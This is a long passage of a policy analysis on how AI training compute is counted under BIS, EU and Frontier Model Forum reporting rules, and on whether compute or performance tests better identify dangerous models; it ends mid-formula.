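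Their argument that post-training is small enough to leave out is weaker now. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. It also estimates that compute for this kind of training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a training stage that used a tenth as much compute as pre-training would catch up in roughly four to seven months. Growth that fast cannot last long, because the stage would soon need all of a developer's chips, but a rule that ignored post-training could miss a large part of the total well before then.

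Repeated fine-tuning is still a good reason to object to cumulative counting. If a company pre-trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and makes 50 specialised versions, a cumulative count puts all 50 over the cutoff. The Frontier Model Forum would have the company report only the best version in a fixed period, such as six months. The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pre-training starts, even after release, as part of the same model, so the 50 versions would count as one model with their compute added together. A developer that releases a model just below the EU's cutoff of 10^25 operations therefore has to keep counting, because later training could take the model over the cutoff.

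**Failed and repeated runs.** Suppose a run crashes after 6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer resumes from a copy of the model saved at 5 × 10^25 and trains it to 9.5 × 10^25. The chips have performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations, including the 10^25 lost in the crash. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions and branches, and the European Commission leaves out experiments that contribute only through what the staff learn from them. Leaving out the lost work in the same way would put the finished model below BIS's cutoff. BIS did not address this case, but the word "using" again suggests the higher number.

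A company would have had to report a training run that passed 10^26 operations even if the run then failed and the company deleted the model, because BIS's trigger was conducting the run. That makes sense for a rule that would also have required companies to report how they protect their training process, since thieves could have copied the weights before the deletion.

**Runs at several sites.** Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. For the model cutoff, a developer can add the operations from each site, and nothing in BIS's text suggests otherwise. The cluster cutoff is easier to stay below. Two sites that can each perform 6 × 10^19 operations per second, joined by a link slower than 300 gigabits per second, are two clusters below the threshold. Together,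 at 40% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 24 days. BIS would have learned of the run but not of the clusters. If two companies each supplied one of the sites, it is unclear from the text which one was "conducting" the run.

### Text that models generate

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes the usual six. Since developers may discard most of the attempts, generating them all can take more compute than training on the ones they keep.

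The hypothetical model below has 400 billion active parameters. Its developer pre-trains it on 30 trillion tokens, then uses it to generate 25 trillion tokens of attempts and trains it on 5 trillion of those.

| Work | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| Learning from 5 trillion tokens of attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
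| Writing 25 trillion tokens of attempts | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Recomputation, if the developer recalculates everything | 2.8 × 10^25 | 1.32 × 10^26 |

The developer crosses 10^26 operations only if the compute used to write the attempts counts. It probably does under BIS's definition, because the attempts are part of how the model learns. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produce any synthetic data (training text written by a model) that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. The Commission does not discuss reinforcement learning in that passage, but private attempts at a task fit its description.

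BIS's text is harder to apply to synthetic data that another model generated beforehand, because no model is being trained during that generation. Generating the data can take substantial compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a model trained on an unusually large share of it, took about 25% of the pre-training budget.

The European Commission exempted public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text, but the exemption has a weakness. A developer that spends 9 × 10^24 operations on training and 2 × 10^24 on generating data is over the EU's cutoff if it keeps the data private, but could apparently get under it by publishing the data. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which should discourage most companies from trying this.

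**Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute in this process: training the student, running the teacher to produce the material the student imitates, and training the teacher.

Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters is trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student model with 100 billion parameters then learns from the teacher's output on another 20 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and running the teacher over the same tokens takes 4 × 10^25, for a total of 5.2 × 10^25. Training the teacher took another 1.2 × 10^26, which would raise the total to 1.72 × 10^26. The student exceeds BIS's cutoff only if the total includes the teacher's training.

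The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. This is practical because the teacher may belong to another company that keeps the model's size secret, and because counting the teacher's compute would make every student of a large teacher reportable, however small the student. If the same US company trained both, the exclusion would have mattered little to BIS, which would have heard about the teacher anyway and could have asked about the student. But BIS could have missed a student distilled from another company's model, since training the student may take little compute and the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

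The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that the quality of this scoring directly affects what the main model learns, and that a developer may use a lot of compute on it. The guidelines are unclear on whether a developer should count the compute used to run a reward model. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests that the developer should count it.

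### Merged and modified models

Developers sometimes combine several trained models by averaging their weights. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce all of those weights, so merging three separately trained models of 4 × 10^25 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. If the three models instead grew out of one shared model of 3.5 × 10^25 operations and each had only 5 × 10^24 of further training, training took only 5 × 10^25 operations in total. A developer should count the shared part once, though the Commission's guidelines do not state this explicitly.

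The Frontier Model Forum adds up the compute when a developer combines models and then trains the combination further. It does not add up the compute of models that only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter. BIS's text did not mention merging. Averaging weights takes very little arithmetic, so a company could have produced the 1.2 × 10^26 model without conducting a reportable run.

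Companies also often modify models that other companies trained. The European Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed one would have been stricter for companies that modify large models. If the original model was in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, which generally means it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on that class's duties.

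Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 4 × 10^25. The added training is 44% of the original compute, so in the EU the company becomes a provider. Under BIS's proposal, it apparently would have had nothing to report, because its own run was well below 10^26 operations, even though the model's total training compute was 1.3 × 10^26.

If a company modifies a model in the systemic-risk class and neither knows nor can estimate how much compute went into the original, the one-third test sets its limit at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that knows the original took 6 × 10^25 operations can use six times as much, up to 2 × 10^25, before it becomes a provider. It could even use more than 10^25 operations of its own without having to notify anyone.

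The one-third threshold may also be too high. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, often at a small fraction of the cost. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach its threshold and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

### How exact the count has to be

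BIS specified no margin of error. The European Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions, estimate the total before pre-training starts and, if they notify the Commission, give the number to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum proposed letting developers leave out minor parts of the calculation if together they changed the total by less than 5%.

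If estimates can be off by 30%, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 could have a true figure on either side of BIS's cutoff. A company that estimated 8 × 10^25 might really use 1.04 × 10^26, and one that estimated 1.4 × 10^26 might use only 9.8 × 10^25. BIS could have asked for a notice whenever an estimate came within 30% of the cutoff. This would have meant little extra work, and a company that made an honest mistake would not have had to worry about the penalties for failing to report.

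Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of counting was not critical, because the compute used in the largest pre-training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% difference is a little over two months of growth. Companies at the frontier will therefore soon pass any fixed cutoff, however they count. The method matters more for a company that plans to stay just below the cutoff, and it could gain far more from a favourable definition of training compute than from a favourable estimate. In the distillation example, leaving out all of the teacher's compute reduces the student's total by a factor of 14.

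## How well training compute picks out the models that matter

BIS would have used the number of operations in training to decide whether a developer had to report, so that number should be related to how dangerous the model is. The relationship is indirect, and it has weakened since the White House set the threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023.

### The argument from scaling laws

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on scaling laws. When researchers train models by the same method with more and more compute, the models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text, falls along a smooth curve. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models pose greater risks, both because many skills have harmful uses and because more people come to rely on the models.

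The links from compute to loss, from loss to ability, and from ability to risk are all loose. Loss can fall smoothly while ability at a particular task jumps, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8 and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

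The link between compute and ability is the easiest to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. They then related a model's capability to its training compute:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much a developer gains from more compute with the same methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that *k* averages 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This substantial effect supports Heim and Koessler's claim that a developer who cuts compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model. But a compute threshold does not account for the formula's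 other term, *b*, which rises as methods improve.

Heim and Koessler's point that training compute can be measured early and cheaply does not depend on scaling laws. A run at the cutoff also costs too much for start-ups and university laboratories, which keeps them out of the rule, but this advantage fades as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $26 million in 2027.

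### Hooker's objections

The best-known criticism of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker headed Cohere For AI at the time, the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains language models. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's primer for policymakers, draws on the essay.

Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for any fixed compute threshold to work. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years.

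These comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can take a lot of compute to train if its developer uses enough text. By the developers' own figures, Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. The six-operations formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. The example still supports Hooker, since the model trained with less compute performed better, but less strongly than a comparison of parameters would. Both models are far below 10^26 operations, so neither shows that BIS's cutoff would have missed a dangerous model.

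Hooker's more basic objection is that scaling laws predict loss, while a regulator needs to know when a model will gain a particular dangerous ability, and forecasts of that have a poor record. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers often fit the curves to fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training another one. Hooker concludes that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10^26, or 10^25, over some other figure.

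Hooker also gives reasons a threshold might catch harmless models. A model that handles many languages needs extra compute for each one, so a developer that adds languages might cross the cutoff without making the model more dangerous. Two models trained with the same amount of compute also count as equally risky under a threshold, even if only one has had safety training.

In their reply to the essay, Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a poor measure of risk but think Hooker pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. Their point answers the complaint about languages but, as with the Center for Data Innovation's objection, not the one about capable models below the cutoff.

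### How fast the same performance gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by asking how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. Their answers differ widely.

The lowest of the main estimates comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the study found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a reduction of about 2.8× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That figure includes gains from post-training, but it relies on only two families of models to estimate what compute contributes.

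Ho and colleagues estimated the rate at about 6× in their 2025 paper. They divided the yearly rise in *b* among leading models (0.297) by the slope *k* (0.168) and took the exponential. The result is very sensitive to *k*. Depending on which Llama family they used, and allowing for statistical error, the rate could be anything from 1× (no improvement) to 50×. Using the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable, they got about 9×.

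MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. MIRI sorted models from 2023 to 2025 into bands by their score on a composite index and tracked the least compute any developer had used to reach each band. That compute fell 16-fold per year in the median band and about 60-fold per year on a weighted average. These figures measure "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly others can match a level that somebody has already reached.

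The table applies each rate to the level of performance that would have required 10^26 operations with the methods of October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | Compute needed in October 2024 | Compute needed in October 2026 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
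| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At 3×, a run that would have cost $70 million costs about $2.6 million three years later, even if chips get no cheaper. At 6×, it costs about $320,000. At 60×, in the bottom row, the run would need only 4.6 × 10^20 operations, which a single H100 performs in two weeks at 40% of its peak speed. It is very unlikely that one chip could now do in that time what would have taken a giant cluster in 2023. Even if 60× is right for the period MIRI studied, it probably doesn't hold over three years.

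MIRI's results also vary widely between bands, from about 2× a year to about 30,000×. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 6× study, made this criticism in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He added that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. He first thought that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the results, but withdrew this after the author left both out and still got a median of 16×. Shah also agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. The author's overall best guess was 20×, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

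Catch-up is more relevant to a compute threshold, because BIS wants to know how soon a developer below the cutoff could match a model above it. Such a developer may copy published methods and learn from the larger model's output. The 3× figure leaves out most of this, so it is better read as a cautious minimum than as a central estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise finds that almost all the evidence points to the compute requirement falling by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It also warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data.

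The gains may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more at larger scale. A developer with a small budget might therefore have gained much less than the average rate implies, in which case the table would overstate how far below the cutoff a dangerous model could be.

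### Gains from teachers and from practice

Distillation is one reason catch-up is so fast, because a student model only has to reproduce answers that its teacher's developer has already used compute to find. The student's own training compute excludes most of that work, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate. Under a compute threshold, some distilled models will count as using much less compute than their abilities would normally suggest.

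Distillation requires an existing teacher model, however, so it is more likely to spread an ability than to produce a new one. BIS might then know of the ability from the teacher's developer without knowing who else had acquired it.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute a less reliable guide to ability. A model that practises on problems with checkable answers can learn to work through them step by step, and an operation spent on this training may improve it more than another operation of pre-training would. Every model that set a new record on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a "reasoning" model of this type, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The record rose by 0.35 a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 a year after that. The faster rise began some months before the first of these models, so reasoning training probably doesn't fully explain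 it.

The clearest case is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). GPT-5 still does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With *k* at 0.168, a developer would have needed e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute, to close this gap of 0.56 with compute alone.

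In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model catch up with others that had orders of magnitude more compute. The 28-fold equivalent is well over one order of magnitude. The comparison is rough, because the slope comes from Llama models and GPT-5 may also have had better pre-training data. Part of the gap also comes from the computation GPT-5 uses when it answers, which counts of training operations exclude.

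### Computation after training

A user can improve a model's results without more training by using more inference compute, the computation involved in running the model. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best.

Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily recognise success, as when trying to break into a computer. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a flaw in only 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who makes 100 of them has a 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, chance of at least one success. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^17 operations for all 100, which is four billionths of BIS's cutoff. A developer that tested the model only once would probably see it fail and could underestimate what it can do for a user who tries repeatedly.

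*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the compute thresholds in existing rules and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. The European Commission counts the operations a developer uses to generate private training data, but not those a finished model uses to answer questions. In the paper's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. If developers could make a trade on that scale in practice, a dangerous model might be trained with a hundredth of the compute at BIS's cutoff.

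One possible fix is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it describes as straightforward but imperfect. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in inference compute exactly offsets a hundredfold cut in training compute, as in the example above.

This sum would be difficult to use in a reporting rule. A developer can estimate total training compute in advance, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, and each user chooses how much inference compute to use. BIS would have to pick a standard amount of inference per task. A low figure would miss what a determined user could do, and a high one would make many ordinary models qualify. The weights in the sum would also depend on the task, because extra attempts help much more when answers are easy to check.

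### How many models are over the cutoff

More models are crossing the cutoff as training budgets grow, even though efficiency gains allow capable models to be trained below it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model over 10^26 operations. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted two publicly available models over that figure and about 30 over 10^25.

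In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed developers would use 30–40% of it to train models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions they found in Epoch AI's records for 2017 to 2023. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

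| Cutoff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Over 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Over 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast agrees with the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning built it with data from those years. Their median for the end of 2024 is stronger evidence, since they mostly left that year out of the fit. It was 23 models over 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. Their records contain only well-known models, which probably makes the medians too low. A shift of compute from training to inference could make the medians too high, and Kumar and Manning had to guess how fast that would happen.

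These counts cover models worldwide, but BIS's rule would have applied to US developers. If US companies developed half of the 24 models expected by the end of 2026, and each company had two, only six companies would have had to report on them. BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies therefore looks reasonable for 2026, even though the number of models is growing quickly. The rule would also have covered large training runs that never led to a release, which Kumar and Manning do not count.

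Kumar and Manning also tried a moving cutoff, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. This covers a median of 14 to 16 new models every year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, which would be convenient for an agency with a fixed staff. But the cutoff rises as the largest runs grow, while the compute needed for any given dangerous ability falls, so the agency would miss more and more models with that ability.

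### Too many and too few at once

A fixed compute cutoff can be too low, because it covers many harmless models, and also too high, because it misses many dangerous ones. Both groups can grow at the same time when training compute is only loosely related to danger.

Kumar and Manning's medians imply roughly 32 new models trained with over 10^25 operations in 2026, of which about 17 are over 10^26. The other 15 or so fall between the two figures. At the cautious rate of 3× a year, a developer in January 2026 needed only about 8 × 10^24 operations to match what 10^26 would have achieved in October 2023. If their developers used methods of average quality, all 15 would therefore match or exceed the performance that the White House's cutoff originally represented, but none would be reportable.

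The 17 models over the cutoff would be much more capable than those the order's drafters could have had in mind. With 3× progress per year, training with 10^26 operations in October 2026 would achieve as much as training with 2.7 × 10^27 in October 2023. Many of these models may still be harmless, for instance because a developer used the extra compute to add languages or video generation.

This evidence doesn't show how many of the 15 missed models are dangerous. The White House set the threshold above any model known in 2023, and never showed that a 10^26 model trained that year would have been dangerous. If danger begins at a much higher level, today's cutoff may still be below it. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only the maximum rate at which an agency needs to lower a threshold, because society may learn to cope with abilities that were once alarming. For example, better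 defences against hacking would make a given level of hacking skill less worrying.

### Two replies and the recent evidence

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the first model to reach a new level of ability is usually one of the largest. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, acknowledges that small models sometimes beat larger ones but notes that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If so, new dangers will appear first in models above the threshold, and officials will have some warning before the same dangers appear in models below it.

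Training compute picks out the leading companies more reliably than the most capable models. GPT-5 scored higher than any other model on Ho and colleagues' list, but OpenAI had probably used more compute on an earlier model, GPT-4.5. Still, a company that reports one very large run can expect questions about its other models too. There is also some evidence that efficiency gains come from developers with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers have to run experiments to find better methods. Once somebody publishes a method, though, others can use it without repeating the experiments.

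How much warning officials get depends on how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times the cutoff. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, other developers could match the model with less than 10^26 operations after about 18 months. At a factor of 6, it would take 11 months, at 16 about seven, and at 60 less than five. BIS's proposed schedule of quarterly notices, followed by 30 days for the company's answers, would fit easily into 18 months. Five months would leave officials very little time to learn of the ability, decide that it was dangerous and prepare for it to spread.

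DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, shows how far below the cutoff a strong follower can be. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twenty-sixth of BIS's cutoff and well below the EU's. The model still scored in the highest band that MIRI studied. Shah predicted that within a year some developer would reach the same band with about 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirteenth as much, and MIRI's author thought this quite likely. BIS's rule would not have applied to DeepSeek, but an American company could use the same method without having to report.

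The other reply, that a screen need not be exact, still holds for the models it catches, because reporting them would take little more work than BIS had planned for. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028 is 34 new models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even if 17 different US companies trained them and each spent the 333 hours BIS estimates, reporting would take about 5,700 hours a year, only slightly above BIS's planned total. The same growth matters more under the EU's AI Act, where the cutoff is lower and a company whose model exceeds it has to do much more than report.

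The reply has held up less well for models below the cutoff. In 2023, a defender could say that almost nothing below 10^26 was capable enough to worry about, since no known model had reached even that figure. That is much harder to say after GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Compute still identifies the few companies with the largest budgets, which are probably still the most likely to produce something new, but it has become a poor way to find everyone who can produce something dangerous.

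### Effective compute

Some researchers would correct for better methods by counting effective compute: the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without the improvements in algorithms since some reference date. In the simplest version, if methods improve by a factor of *g* each year,

effective compute = actual compute × *g*^(years since the reference date).

A run of 10^24 operations in October 2026, measured against October 2023, has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 if *g* is 3 and 2.2 × 10^26 if *g* is 6. With a cutoff of 10^26 effective operations, the developer would have to report only if *g* is 6. Both rates come from serious studies, and BIS would have had to defend choosing one over the other.

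This version also multiplies every developer's compute by 27, which has the same effect as dividing the cutoff by 27, so an agency could simply lower the cutoff and spare developers the calculation. It would not distinguish a developer with excellent methods from one with poor ones, which is the main thing an efficiency correction should do.

To distinguish them, the agency would have to measure each model's performance and estimate its effective compute from the result. Heim and Koessler give the example of a model with four times the effective compute of GPT-4, as measured by loss. Loss is fairly easy to measure and hard to manipulate, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice. Scores on practical tests reflect the risk more closely but are easier to manipulate. With either measure, nobody can calculate effective compute until the model is at least partly trained, which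 is also a problem with performance triggers. To check the figure, officials might also need to see the methods that a company most wants to keep secret.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now. They consider it more useful inside companies, which have the data to compare a new model with their own earlier ones. Several leading developers already use it to decide when to pause training and test a model.

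An outsider has much less to work with. The figure of 28 for GPT-5 is an estimate of its effective compute relative to GPT-4.5, and it depends on a slope taken from another company's models. The estimate is about 16 with the slope from the Llama 2 family and over 100 with the slope from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. A company whose duty to report depended on the choice of slope would have good grounds to dispute whichever figure BIS used.

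## How to write a performance-based trigger

Officials would have to measure a model's performance before they could calculate its effective compute. They could skip that calculation and base the reporting requirement on measured performance instead. The Center for Data Innovation wanted this kind of trigger, but a drafter would first have to decide what to test, what score requires a report, who runs the test and when, how hard the testers try, and what happens to a model that scores just below the cutoff.

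### The case for testing performance

BIS wanted reports largely because of what models can do, and a performance trigger measures that directly. It would cover a language model that is good at exploiting software flaws, no matter how little compute its developer used, but not a large weather-forecasting model or a chatbot whose developer passed 10^26 operations only by adding languages.

A performance-based threshold stays relevant as training methods improve. The compute needed for a given ability falls every year, but the ability to break into a typical company's network without human help means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2023. A test can also measure gains from learning from a larger model or reasoning for longer, which the model's own training compute largely leaves out.

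The drawback is that somebody also has to test the models that turn out not to be reportable. Suppose a thorough test costs $100,000 and one model in 500 crosses the cutoff. Developers then spend $50 million on testing for every model they report, five times the $10 million that the earlier example assumed a report of a dangerous model was worth. The rule could let developers skip the thorough test if their model does worse on cheap public benchmarks than a model that testers have already cleared. If that exempted 95% of models, none of them dangerous, the cost would fall to $2.5 million per report.

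### What to test

Developers already publish scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics, coding and science questions. Using those scores would cost almost nothing and might catch a danger that nobody had thought to list, but a high general score is only indirect evidence of danger. Dangerous-capability evaluations give more direct evidence, but they cost more, and each covers only one danger, so they would miss a model that is dangerous in some other way.

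FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent test of the specific kind. Scale AI built the test, DualChem, with a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 leading models. They typically got half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. The models also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use.

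Accuracy and how often a model answers are separate results, and a drafter has to choose which one the trigger uses. BIS's definition of a dual-use foundation model was based on a model's underlying ability, even if the developer had added safeguards. On that approach, the trigger should use accuracy, and a model that refused every question would need to be retested with its refusals removed.

Specific tests suit a rule about weapons and cyberattacks better than a general score, which is more useful for deciding which models need those tests.

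### Which score counts as crossing

A cutoff of 60% on DualChem would cover the best models and exclude typical ones. The published scores don't show whether a novice could make something dangerous with a model that scores 60% but not with one that scores 50%. Any round percentage has this problem, and Hooker makes the same criticism of the 10^26 compute threshold.

Comparing the model with people gives the number more meaning. A rule might apply when a model finds as many software flaws in a week as a professional would. Better still is to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what somebody can do:

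uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Measuring uplift, or how much a model improves people's performance, comes closest to what officials want to know, but it requires an experiment with people. Suppose 100 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, half of them with the model. If 30% succeed with it and 10% without, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points, so the true uplift could be from 5 to 35 points. The experiment might also take weeks, and few developers could repeat it for every new version.

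A practical rule would use an automated test. It would set the cutoff below the level at which experts expect real danger, because an unnecessary report is a small burden.

### Who runs the test, and when

The developer has the model, staff and hardware to test long before anyone else, but it also has an interest in a low score. Government testers don't share that interest and may know attack methods they can't disclose, but they need access to the model and enough staff to keep up with every developer. For a reporting duty, the developer's own test is probably good enough as a first step, because officials can run their own tests after the developer reports.

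Nobody can test a model six months before its training begins, so a performance trigger has to apply later than BIS's notice did. Testing a half-trained model gives the most warning, though post-training may change the result a great deal. Testing just before release is easier to define, but it misses models that a company uses only internally or whose weights are stolen before release. A rule could require one test after pre-training, another before anyone outside the training team uses the model, and further tests every six months while it stays in use. For a model with published weights, the test before publication matters most because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

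### How hard the testers should try

Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance: prompting it well, giving it tools, training it further and letting it use more computation. Testing the product as sold is cheap and repeatable, and shows what an ordinary user gets. A determined attacker will do more, so a trigger meant to find dangerous models should account for that extra effort. But testers can always try another technique, so a rule that demanded "maximum" elicitation would leave developers unsure when they had finished.

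A fixed budget solves this, but the size of the budget then affects which models are reportable. Suppose a rule applies if at least one successful attack is more likely than not. The model in the earlier example, whose attacks work in 2% of attempts, would not be reportable if tested with 10 attempts, which give an 18% chance of success, but would be with 35, which give a 51% chance. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the spending limit as carefully as the score.

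The trigger also has to specify what counts as the model. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together, sharing memory and using tools. A test of one model alone would miss these abilities. A developer can't test every possible combination, but it could at least test the ones it sells.

### Scores near the cutoff

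Even a well-run test gives an uncertain score. On a 600-question test with a cutoff of 60%, chance variation in the questions alone creates a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. A model that scores 57% might score above 60% on another 600 questions of the same kind.

The same test can support both a duty to report and a ban on sales, with different cutoffs. The developer should report any score of 56% or higher. For a ban, officials should wait for a score above 64% or test again with more questions.

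### A worked example: 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Suppose BIS had adopted this clause:

> A developer must notify BIS within ten days of learning that a model it trained has scored 150 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI builds the index with the method that Ho and colleagues developed, which treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and each model as having a capability:

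expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

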